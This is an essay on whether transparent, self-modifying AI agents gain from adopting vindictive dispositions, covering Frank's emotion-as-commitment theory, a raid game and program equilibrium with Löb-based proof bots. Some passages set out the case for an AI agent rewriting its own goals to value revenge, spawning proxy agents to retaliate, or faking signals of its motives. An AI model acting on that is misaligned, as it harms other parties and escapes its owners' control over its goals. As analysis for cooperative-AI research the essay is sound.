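# Whether transparent, self-modifying AI agents gain from adopting vindictive dispositions

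## Why a readiness to take revenge might be worth having

A vindictive disposition is an agent's lasting motive to harm whoever has wronged it, even when the harm brings the agent no further benefit. Few people want to provoke someone known for taking revenge whatever the consequences, even though each act of revenge involves some loss for the avenger and comes too late to undo the injury. Several economists have argued from this that anger and vengefulness survive because they make threats believable, and Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on the idea. The argument belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Such agents may be able to read each other's code, rewrite their own goals, or hand the decision to retaliate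 to a separate program disposed to retaliate.

### A raid, and a threat nobody believes

Suppose agent A holds goods worth 10 and agent B holds nothing. B can raid A and take goods worth 4. A can then yield or retaliate. Retaliating recovers nothing, and it reduces A's payoff by a further 3 and B's by 6. With A's payoff written first, the outcomes are (10, 0) if B does not raid, (6, 4) if B raids and A yields, and (3, −2) if B raids and A retaliates. The two agents meet only once, and both know these payoffs.

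Game theorists solve this kind of problem backwards, from the last decision to the first. After a raid, A gets 6 if it does not retaliate and 3 if it does, so an A that cares only about its own goods does not retaliate. B can work this out in advance, so it expects 4 from raiding and 0 from not raiding, and it raids. A may announce beforehand that it will retaliate, but the announcement doesn't change the payoffs, so A would still take the 6 after a raid.

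The standard account of this difficulty comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), distinguished threats from warnings. Someone who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. A threat, in the strict sense, is a declaration that he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. He has no incentive to carry it out, before the event or after, but he does have an incentive to bind himself to it, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. The threat fails unless he can rearrange or display his incentives so that the other side expects him to go through with it. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* makes the same point about war. Saying that one will fight does not make it true, and even when it is true, saying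 so does not always persuade anyone.

B does not need to be certain that A will retaliate, however. If B thinks A will retaliate with probability p, B's expected gain from a raid is 4(1 − p) − 2p, or 4 − 6p, which is negative when p is above two thirds. To deter B, A must raise B's estimate from near zero to above two thirds.

Nash equilibrium, the usual test for a stable outcome, does not by itself exclude threats that would be irrational to carry out. It requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone (Myerson, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, 2009; Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). If neither player randomizes, the raid game has two such equilibria. In one, B raids and A yields. In the other, A plans to retaliate and B stays at home, and A loses nothing by its plan because it never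 has to retaliate. Theorists exclude the second with a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the plans to form an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that the players never reach. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applies this test to a one-shot threat and finds that the threat is not credible, because rational agents never carry it out.

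People often don't behave this way. The same agenda cites the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The theory predicts that the second player will accept any amount, however small. People typically refuse unfair splits, in effect paying to retaliate against someone who has treated them badly.

### What a taste for revenge changes

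Now give A some satisfaction from revenge, worth v. After a raid, A compares 6 with 3 + v, and retaliates whenever v is more than 3. With v at 5 the game looks like this:

| Outcome | A's goods | B's goods | A's satisfaction, all told |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stays at home | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B raids, A yields | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B raids, A retaliates | 3 | −2 | 8 |

B sees that a raid would leave it with −2, so it stays home. A keeps all 10, which is 4 more than it would keep without its readiness to take revenge, and it never has to act on that readiness.

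Material payoff is what an agent or its owner actually gains or loses, while subjective utility is whatever drives the agent's choices, here including the pleasure of revenge. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, make the same distinction when they describe a branch of evolutionary theory in which agents optimise for their subjective preferences while selection acts on the fitness that those preferences produce. The claim that vindictiveness benefits an agent has to be about material payoff. Otherwise it is empty, because one could make any disposition count as beneficial by having the agent enjoy the results. Myerson gives a similar reason why economists usually assume that people's motives are selfish, material and fixed, which is that a theorist who may adjust preferences at will can "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it.

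A gets the material payoff of 10 only if it is vindictive, and B knows this, before B decides whether to raid. If B cannot tell that A is vindictive, B raids, A strikes back, and A ends with 3, which is worse than the 6 it would have had with no taste for revenge. Acquiring the taste after the raid does no good either.

A disposition to take revenge can also be too strong. If v exceeds 7, a raid followed by revenge is worth more to A (3 + v) than peace (10). A still deters B, but it would rather be raided, so it has a reason to invite a raid.

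A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to if it responds as well as it can. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes this as what a player would get if everyone else conspired to make her miserable. A's minmax value is 6 in material terms, because the worst B can do is raid, and A's best reply is then to yield. B's is 0, because B can always stay at home. A self-interested A therefore gets only its minmax value, whereas a visibly vindictive A keeps everything and holds B to 0.

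Schelling saw revenge as one of several ways to make a threat credible. He also lists manoeuvres that leave the threatener no option but to act, give the decision to someone with a motive to punish (his example is sadists), or make backing down more painful than going ahead. In the raid, A could post a bond that it forfeits if it yields. The bond works once it is larger than 3, the same threshold as for v, because a penalty for yielding affects A's choice in the same way as an equal pleasure in retaliating. A person might also pretend that his desire for revenge outweighs the damage to himself, but Schelling thought this "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful."

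He concluded more broadly that being visibly rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. He had heard second-hand that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate attitudes that make them hard to threaten, such as indifference to their own injury. He also thought a threat need not hurt its target more than its maker to work. If A lost 30 instead of 3 by retaliating, a taste for revenge worth more than 30 would keep B at home just as well, provided B believed A had it and made no mistake.

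### Spite, punishment and fixed rules

In ordinary speech, people don't distinguish vindictiveness from several other things that would also make A strike back. Macé and colleagues define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Vengefulness is spite triggered by a perceived wrong to the agent or a perceived violation of a norm. Spite can also be directed at a particular group or at other agents in general.

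Vindictiveness is useful because A attacks only if B raids. General spite would not deter B. Suppose A would attack whether or not B raided, and B would lose 6 from the attack either way. B would then end up with −6 by staying at home and −2 by raiding, so it would do better to raid.

Instrumental punishment is retaliation that an agent carries out only because it expects to gain more than it loses. If A and B will meet again, and striking back now would deter B from one later raid, A accepts a loss of 3 to avoid a loss of 4, without needing any desire for revenge. This is how agents build credibility through repeated dealings. But A loses this motive when there is no later raid to prevent and nobody is watching, and B may know that, whereas a vindictive A would strike back even at their last meeting.

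Human revenge seems to be largely vindictive. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review of the psychological literature by Joshua Jackson and two co-authors. People asked to justify their revenge talk about deterrence. But when they set the severity of a punishment, they attend more to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another, and in economic games they punish partners they know they will not meet again. The reviewers suspect that the talk of deterrence is rationalisation. That would fit the economists' story reasonably well, since a motive that disappeared whenever punishment could no longer deter would be no help in a one-off encounter. It also means that nothing in the motive limits the punishment to what deterrence requires.

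The distinction between a vindictive agent and one that follows a fixed rule to retaliate is easier to miss, because B would stay at home in either case. A simple example of such a rule is "grim trigger", a strategy for repeated games that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes as a means of guaranteeing a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated, also had no vindictive disposition. Vindictive dispositions and fixed rules are both commitment devices, which fix an agent's later conduct in a way others can rely on. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) divides such devices into "soft" ones, which change an agent's incentives, and "hard" ones, which remove options. A vindictive disposition is a soft device, while writing A's code without any instruction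 for yielding is a hard one.

The vindictive A and the rule-bound A act differently when circumstances change. If v is 5 and A's loss from retaliating rises from 3 to 7, the vindictive A gives up, while the rule-bound A retaliates regardless. But a rule covers only the events and responses written into it, whereas a vindictive agent can judge for itself whether it has been wronged and look for other ways to hurt B if the obvious one is blocked. Macé and colleagues add that preferences tend to last longer than other parts of an agent's policy, because agents generally work to preserve them.

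### What AI agents may be able to do that people cannot

People show their tempers through angry faces and reputations, both of which can be faked or misread. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda points out that evolution has given AI agents no credible signs of anger. But they may have transparency, the degree to which one agent can inspect the code, weights or goals that determine another's conduct. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way humans cannot. Full transparency is the limiting case. Duclaux and colleagues note that in most practical settings an agent can only query another without seeing its weights, or knows little more than that both come from the same family of models. The difference between full and partial transparency matters a good deal to A, because A gets 3 if its taste for revenge is unseen.

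An AI agent's goals may also be editable. An employer who wants a tougher negotiator has to find one, because there are limits to what anyone can make an employee want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that the owner of an AI agent could in principle choose its preferences quite freely. They add that the agent might do the same for itself, adopting new preferences because a later self that holds them will better serve its current ones. In the raid, an A that cares only about its goods and expects B to inspect it gains by setting its own v to 5, because it then expects to keep 10 instead of 6. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) counts changes to an agent's own values, along with delegation to a successor, among the commitments open to advanced AIs.

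Software agents can delegate easily because they are easy to copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld remark that an AI agent may well deal with a copy or near-copy of itself, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that a copy of a model with a different initial prompt might have very different goals. A could therefore keep its own goals and start a second agent with limited permissions and instructions to avenge any raid. This proxy would have both the authority and the motive to retaliate, whatever A later wanted.

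Some of these abilities are more developed than others. Anyone can copy a model and change its prompt. Choosing its goals precisely is much harder, and Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what the agents they train are optimising for. Even if an agent gave B all its weights, B might still be unable to tell whether it would take revenge.

Some hold that transparent, self-modifying agents gain from vindictive dispositions, because an agent that others can see is ready to retaliate keeps what it has and seldom needs to act on the threat. Others reply that agents able to read each other's code can get the same deterrence without any desire to do harm, by using conditional programs, which choose an action according to the other agent's program. A third group fears the power to install vindictive dispositions at all, because it gives every side a reason to commit itself before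 the others do and could leave them all committed to a fight that none of them wanted.

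## The case that vindictive dispositions pay when they can be seen

The case for vindictive dispositions rests on three premises. An agent does better when others expect it to retaliate. In a one-off encounter, others expect this only of an agent that is vindictive by nature. And others can see, at least roughly, what an agent's nature is. If so, an agent gains by having a vindictive nature, and an agent that can choose its own motives should choose vindictive ones. The argument also assumes that the agent can't drop the motive once someone has wronged it, that it doesn't mistake the innocent for wrongdoers, and that its opponents haven't all adopted the same disposition. This section grants these assumptions, though any of them could fail.

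### Frank's briefcase

Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, imagines that Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase and Smith wants it. If Smith steals it and Jones presses charges, Jones will get the briefcase back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but the day in court will cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to make an example of Smith. If Jones cares only about money, he will let the theft go, and Smith, who knows this, can steal without fear. But if Smith knows that the theft would make Jones angry enough to give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see justice done, he will leave the briefcase alone.

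Pressing charges costs Jones a net $100, so acting on his anger has to be worth more than $100 to him, just as A's taste for revenge in the raid has to be worth more than 3. Frank compares such feelings to a tax, because a person who is wronged and doesn't get even goes on feeling aggrieved, and the prospect of that feeling discourages inaction. He adds that the commitment is neither strict nor irrevocable, since people sometimes put up with the feeling, as dieters put up with hunger. When he calls the angry Jones irrational, he means only that Jones acts against his material interest.

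Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, had already asked what would happen if people could pick such feelings for themselves. Economists normally take an agent's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that describes what the agent wants, as given. Frank instead explained tastes by their usefulness. His model covers situations in which people need to bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive, and it produces tastes very different from those in conventional models. The paper's main example is honesty. A blush may give away a lie, but where trust matters there can be "great advantage in being known to be a blusher."

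The same reasoning applies to revenge. In the raid, an A that wants only goods does best by also giving itself a desire for revenge that B can see.

In his preface, Frank credits the idea to earlier writers, including Schelling, George Akerlof and Jack Hirshleifer, who set it out in a 1984 paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Hirshleifer (1993) later distinguished two kinds of emotion in *The Affections and the Passions*. Affections are steady goodwill or ill will towards particular people, while passions are reactions to friendly or unfriendly acts. Vindictiveness is a passion in this sense. Either kind can induce a selfish party to cooperate, but Hirshleifer insisted that an emotional agent survives competition with a coolly self-interested one only if it gains materially.

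Hirshleifer also found a case where emotion loses. The "Silver Rule", a reactive strategy related to tit for tat, loses out to rational self-interest unless the Silver Rule player is likely enough to detect that its opponent is selfish. In Frank's story, Smith has to recognize Jones's disposition, but Hirshleifer's reactive player also has to recognize its opponent's.

*Emotions as strategic signals*, a critical review of Frank's theory, interprets him as committed to a version of David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", an idea that it says critics have devastated. A constrained maximiser still wants the larger payoff but cooperates with others who are disposed to do the same. The obvious objection is that such an agent has no reason to keep cooperating when defecting would bring it more. I think this is a serious problem for an agent that merely resolves to take revenge, but not for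 the vindictive A, which values retaliating at 8 and yielding at 6 after a raid and so prefers to retaliate. The argument therefore depends on a real change in what the agent wants.

### Whether visible anger changes anyone's mind

Some experimental evidence suggests that people give way to a threat when the person making it looks angry. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe an online ultimatum game over one dollar, in which the responder could send the proposer a written demand and a short video before the proposer made an offer. The responder was in fact an actress, who showed an angry or a neutral face. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference. Responders often reject offers below half anyway, so that demand was believable without anger. Reed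 and DeScioli conclude that the angry face worked by making a doubtful threat more credible, not simply by intimidating proposers.

The experiment used tiny stakes and measured what proposers offered, so it can't show whether an angry temper benefits someone over a lifetime of dealings. The anger was also a trained performance, so proposers responded to an angry look without seeing the motive behind it.

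*Credible Threats* (2025) sets out a theory in which spoken or written threats work through beliefs and emotions, and can have large effects where the standard theory predicts none. For creatures that get angry, announcing a threat may therefore help make it believable.

### How much the other side has to see

Frank considered visibility the central question and wrote that none of the predecessors he lists had worked on it. Much of his evidence concerns small bodily signs such as posture, breathing, tone of voice and facial tension. He describes a political rally in Berkeley where an Irish setter wandered through an excited crowd, picked out a young man who sat drugged and expressionless on some steps, and urinated on his back. Frank thought the man's problem was that he had failed to let the dog know he might get angry.

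The signs need not be perfect. Frank compares them to a weather forecast, which is useful even if it gives only a 20% chance of rain. The raid game shows roughly how reliable they must be. Suppose B meets one agent from a large population of vindictive and ordinary agents, and sees its motives with probability q. Otherwise, B goes by the share of vindictive agents in the population, and stays at home if that share is above two thirds. On average, each kind of agent then keeps the following amount of goods:

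| Chance that B sees the motive | Vindictive agent, when its kind is rare | Ordinary agent, same population | Vindictive agent, when its kind is common | Ordinary agent, same population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Here "rare" means a share below two thirds. A rare vindictive agent keeps 3 + 7q on average, which is more than 6 when q is above three sevenths, or about 43%. When q is below that threshold, vindictiveness can persist where it is already common but can't spread where it is rare.

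If B never sees an agent's disposition, vindictive agents lose badly when rare and only tie with ordinary agents when common. Accidental raids break the tie, because each one lowers a vindictive agent's payoff by 3 more than an ordinary agent's. The vindictive share then shrinks, and once it falls below two thirds, deliberate raids resume and vindictive agents do much worse.

Economists have studied this selection of preferences by material payoff more generally in what they call the indirect evolutionary approach. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, explain that preferences which depart from material payoff usually survive in these models because they work as commitments, much as Schelling and Frank described. However, the models assume that agents can at least partly observe one another's preferences. Heller and Mohlin cite Ok and Vega-Redondo, Ely and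 Yilankaya, and others as confirming that the degree of observation decisively affects which preferences evolve. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, summarise the usual result when agents meet at random and can't observe preferences: selection weakly favours preferences that maximise material payoff, where "weakly" allows for ties like the one in the table.

*Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002) models vengefulness among agents who sometimes act by mistake and sometimes misread each other, and finds two possible long-run outcomes. In one, vengeful and non-vengeful agents both survive and gain from dealing with each other. In the other, only the non-vengeful survive and those mutual gains disappear. So a population may end up with no vengeful agents even where visible vengefulness can be an advantage.

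Heller and Mohlin also let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Sophistication itself lowers an agent's payoff, but it sometimes lets the agent mislead a less sophisticated one about its preferences and intentions. They find that, in almost all games, only outcomes that maximise the total material payoff can be stable. This helps vindictiveness only where the threat of punishment protects that total. If A yields to a raid, 4 moves from A to B and the total stays at 10, so efficiency alone gives no reason to expect a disposition that prevents raids.

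The table also helps answer the complaint that revenge is wasted effort. A vindictive A loses nothing to revenge when the threat works, and 3 when it fails. Each raid prevented saves A 4, so A gains from the disposition if it prevents more than three in every seven raids that would otherwise take place. Frank acknowledges that failures can do serious harm. He opens his first chapter with the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia who killed each other for more than 35 years, although either could have stopped by leaving the latest attack unavenged. The losses from such a feud are easy to see, whereas nobody can count the attacks that fear of revenge prevented. But the feud is still a problem for the argument, since each family can hardly have doubted that the other was vindictive, yet the attacks continued.

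### Reading code and editing goals

AI agents look like a better case than people because others might be able to inspect them instead of relying on blushes and reputations. If B can read the part of A's code or weights that determines how A responds to a raid, q is close to 1, and a vindictive A keeps nearly all of its 10. Much weaker evidence could be enough, because the threshold in the raid is 43%. Ao and Wu mention two sources of such evidence. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" with details such as its provider, version and capabilities. Recent studies have also found that different AI systems leave persistent stylistic fingerprints in what they write. If B knows which model it is dealing with, it may know how that model has reacted to provocation before, though neither source certifies how an agent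 will behave, as Ao and Wu note about the cards. An agent might also be able to fake the evidence.

People also have little direct control over their dispositions. Frank thinks they have to cultivate them by practice, which is why he sees a tip left in a restaurant one will never visit again as an investment in one's own honesty. An owner who could set an AI agent's goals directly could skip the practice and also choose the strength of the motive, which people can't do with anger. In the raid, the owner would choose a v a little above 3, enough to deter B but too weak to make A welcome a fight or pursue revenge regardless of the losses.

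One part of Frank's case is weaker, however, for agents whose motives can be designed. Collins (2012), in the review *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, asks why evolution would use something as roundabout as emotion to get people to protect their interests. Frank's answer, as Collins explains it, is that evolution builds on what already exists. People give too much weight to immediate gains and losses, and anger pushes them to punish a cheat when protecting their reputation is worth the immediate loss. Collins thinks rational calculation can sometimes motivate this without anger. An AI agent built to give the future its proper weight would not need anger for that purpose. It would still need more than calculation in a case like that of Jones, who is leaving town and has no future dealings to protect.

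Vindictive motives might also arise without anyone choosing them. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could select for spite because other agents expect a spiteful agent to bear large costs in a conflict, and so comply with it more. This is the mechanism of the indirect evolutionary approach, with training in place of natural selection. But they expect other agents to react too little to differences in spite, either because those agents lack information about what shapes an AI's preferences or because they have already made commitments of their own. They use this to argue that making an AI less spiteful would do little harm to its bargaining position. If they are right, making it more spiteful would not help much either, which would weaken the first premise of the case for vindictiveness even if agents could inspect each other fairly well.

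### Letting someone else take revenge

An agent can also keep its own motives and hand the decision to someone with different ones, as Schelling pointed out with his example of sadists. Ao and Wu report that Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied the general case, in which principals delegate decisions to agents under contracts that everyone can observe. Such contracts work as commitments and can support cooperative outcomes that the principals could not reach by playing the game themselves.

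Suppose A gives a guard sole authority to retaliate after a raid, and B can see the arrangement. The loss of 3 from retaliating falls on A, so the guard needs only the slightest taste for revenge, whereas A would need one worth more than 3. This advantage disappears if the guard can accept payment not to retaliate. After a raid, A would pay anything up to 3 to call the guard off, so the threat holds only if revenge is worth more than 3 to the guard, the same threshold as for A. A principal who wants the threat to survive such bargaining therefore has reason to choose a guard who really wants revenge over one who cares mainly about money. B also has to know about any private agreement between A and the guard, because the public contract won't deter raids if a secret one cancels it.

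Ao and Wu apply the idea of commitment by delegation to AI, although the commitment in their model is to cooperate. People choose an AI agent to act for them in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One agent, which Ao and Wu call "moral", can only cooperate. The other leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. Some users are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate with them. Users can see each other's choice of agent but not each other's preferences.

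In Ao and Wu's example, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, but with it, some of them cooperate once their share is above one sixth. The choice of AI is a visible commitment that changes how others respond, even though everyone's preferences stay hidden.

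The commitment also leaves its users open to exploitation. If 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 70% of them adopt the moral AI. Conditional cooperators then earn about 1.31 on average and selfish users earn 2.12, compared with 1 for everyone without the technology. Because higher-earning preferences spread, the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth, where nobody uses the moral AI. Less visibility makes the commitment less attractive. If users see each other's choice only half the time, adoption stops when the share of conditional cooperators falls to one third.

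The model therefore supports the claim that a visible choice of AI agent can work as a commitment, but it doesn't test a commitment to retaliate. A selfish user gains by defecting against an agent that can only cooperate, whereas B loses 2 by raiding an agent that is certain to strike back. Ao and Wu come closer to deterrence in a variant where users may refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained. In one equilibrium, selfish users adopt the moral AI too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them, and both kinds of user earn 3, but other equilibria still favour selfish users.

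## The case that conditional programs make vindictiveness unnecessary

A desire for revenge protects agent A only because agent B can see how A would respond to a raid. If B learns this by reading A's code, A's owner could program the response directly, without giving A a desire for revenge. This is the main argument against giving transparent agents vindictive dispositions, and it comes from a branch of game theory that studies programs that can read each other's code.

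### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program without seeing the other player's. Each program then takes the other's source code as input and outputs a move, and the players receive the payoffs for that pair of moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could have done better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), although a few economists had studied similar games before him. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

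His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programmers, each deciding whether to open some disk space to the public (cooperate) or keep it closed (defect). Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Promising to cooperate unconditionally doesn't help, because the other player would defect and take the 4. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that, unlike an unconditional commitment, one that depends on the other player's conduct can overcome this dilemma.

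Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program, however sophisticated, faces a defector and can get at most 1, so switching lowers that player's payoff by at least 2. The programs cooperate even though the players meet only once and neither program contains anything like goodwill or resentment.

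This program's weakness is that the texts have to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one player adding a comment to the code, which makes both programs defect even though comments have no effect on what a program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques." A programmer can add a list of other acceptable programs, but then has to know in advance which ones should be on it. Anger doesn't require the two sides to be alike, since Smith can have nothing in common with Jones and still leave the briefcase alone.

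One repair is to run the other program and copy its move. Two such programs would run each other forever, so *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a version that cooperates with a small probability ε without running its opponent, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without running its opponent, and every run above it copies that move. A player who always defects against this program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no better than the 3 from cooperating as long as ε is at most two thirds.

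### Why two wary programs cooperate

Another repair replaces the comparison of texts with a proof. Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only for proofs of up to k characters. If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its owner never gets 0.

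Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, provided k is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. The search for a proof looks bound to run out, which would leave both at their default of defecting. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty at several talks what the programs would do, and gave them five minutes to discuss it. Around 95% guessed that both would defect.

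The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that applies to any proof system including the standard axioms of arithmetic. Suppose that, for some statement P, the system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true." The theorem guarantees that the system can then prove P itself. The system can therefore prove such a sentence only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because it seems that a sensible system should be able to prove it for every statement.

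Now take two proof-searching programs, X and Y, perhaps by different authors, and let P be the statement "X and Y both cooperate."

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then "Y cooperates" has a proof too, and so does "X cooperates", because each is half of P.
2. X searches for a proof that Y cooperates, so X finds one and cooperates. Y does the same. P is therefore true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the code of X and Y, so the proof system can go through them as well. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true."
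4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Since P has a proof, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument for cooperation rests mainly on Löb's theorem, whose proof avoids the apparent infinite regress. Critch and colleagues summarise that proof with a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then X and Y cooperate." Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof that X and Y cooperate, and once there is such a proof, they do cooperate. So if S is provable, X and Y cooperate. This is what S states, so the reasoning proves S, and X and Y therefore cooperate. The proof doesn't need an endless chain of one program reasoning about the other, because S refers to its own provability in a single step.

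The same reasoning does not show that the two programs defect, because they act on proofs of cooperation and ignore proofs of defection. Critch and colleagues reverse this in a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, by the same argument with the two moves exchanged, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier and never takes advantage of a cooperator. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider moving from CUPOD's kind of rule to DUPOC's. Two organisations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other could stop cooperating once they do.

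Real programs have to limit how long they search for a proof. A limit of ten characters would be too short to prove even that a program which always defects will defect. The argument still holds because a bounded version of Löb's theorem covers proofs of limited length and guarantees cooperation when the limit, k, is large enough. Trying every string in alphabetical order would still take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the order of the search doesn't affect the result, so a designer can have each program try the known proof first, and both searches then end almost at once.

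Programs of this kind can cooperate without resembling each other. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different proof systems. Oesterheld compared four programs, three that search for proofs and the one that sometimes cooperates without examining its opponent, and proved that every pair cooperates given suitable settings, whereas the copy-matching program cooperates with none of them.

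Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, one of the four, to correct what they see as a fault in FairBot. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a constant defector. A program therefore has to be ready to punish defection to get PrudentBot's cooperation, so readiness to retaliate is an advantage in a population that contains PrudentBot. This is much as Frank would have predicted, although here the readiness is a property of the code and involves no feeling.

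### Checking the theory by computer

These arguments are easy to get wrong by hand. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues published a version of the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. The formalization confirms that two DUPOCs cooperate, and it establishes what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open.

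The answer follows from a symmetry. Suppose we swap the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in both programs, including in the statements they try to prove. Every proof becomes another valid proof of the same length, so each search succeeds or fails as before, and each program makes the opposite of its original move. But the swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the match is the same as before with the programs' positions reversed. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate, whatever the value of k. Giving others the benefit of the doubt thus fails against both opponents, because CUPOD defects against its own copy and loses to DUPOC.

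Duclaux and colleagues also examined a set of eight programs that can read each other in full. In one group of equilibria the players always cooperate, in another they always defect, and the third group is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate with probability 11/18. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. In simulations where the more successful programs spread through a population, every run ended in full cooperation. A few of the match results used in these simulations assume an answer to an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. With the opposite answer, 95.9% of the runs ended in full cooperation.

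All of these programs are short and written for the purpose. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that program equilibrium has remained largely theoretical because most learning agents are neural networks, whose parameters other agents can't interpret. They propose that language models write and read the agents' strategies as ordinary code instead.

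### Punishment that costs the punisher

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case for the argument that programs can replace vindictiveness. The punishment is defection, which a selfish player would choose anyway, so a program loses nothing by punishing. In the raid, by contrast, A loses 3 by retaliating. Covering cases like this requires a more general result.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) models players who each choose a commitment device, which could be a program, a contract or an agent with fixed instructions. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse for a client than any other choice, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate.

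Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each device respond only to the other player's device, not to the move it produces. They also let either player decline to commit and play the original game.

The commitment theorem applies to any two-player game with a finite number of moves. For each outcome, or random mixture of outcomes, that gives both players at least their minmax value (the lowest payoff the other player can force on them), some pair of commitments produces it in equilibrium. The folk theorem for repeated games gives the same range of outcomes, but here the players need to meet only once.

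The proof gives each player's commitment three parts: a target mixture of outcomes, a number between 0 and 1 that the player picks at random, and a fallback move. If the two targets agree, the commitment devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the target mixture. Neither player can bias this draw, because the other's random number makes every fractional part equally likely. If the targets differ, both players use their fallback moves, each chosen to hold the other player to her minmax value. A player therefore has no reason to abandon the agreed target, since she would get at most her minmax value by doing so.

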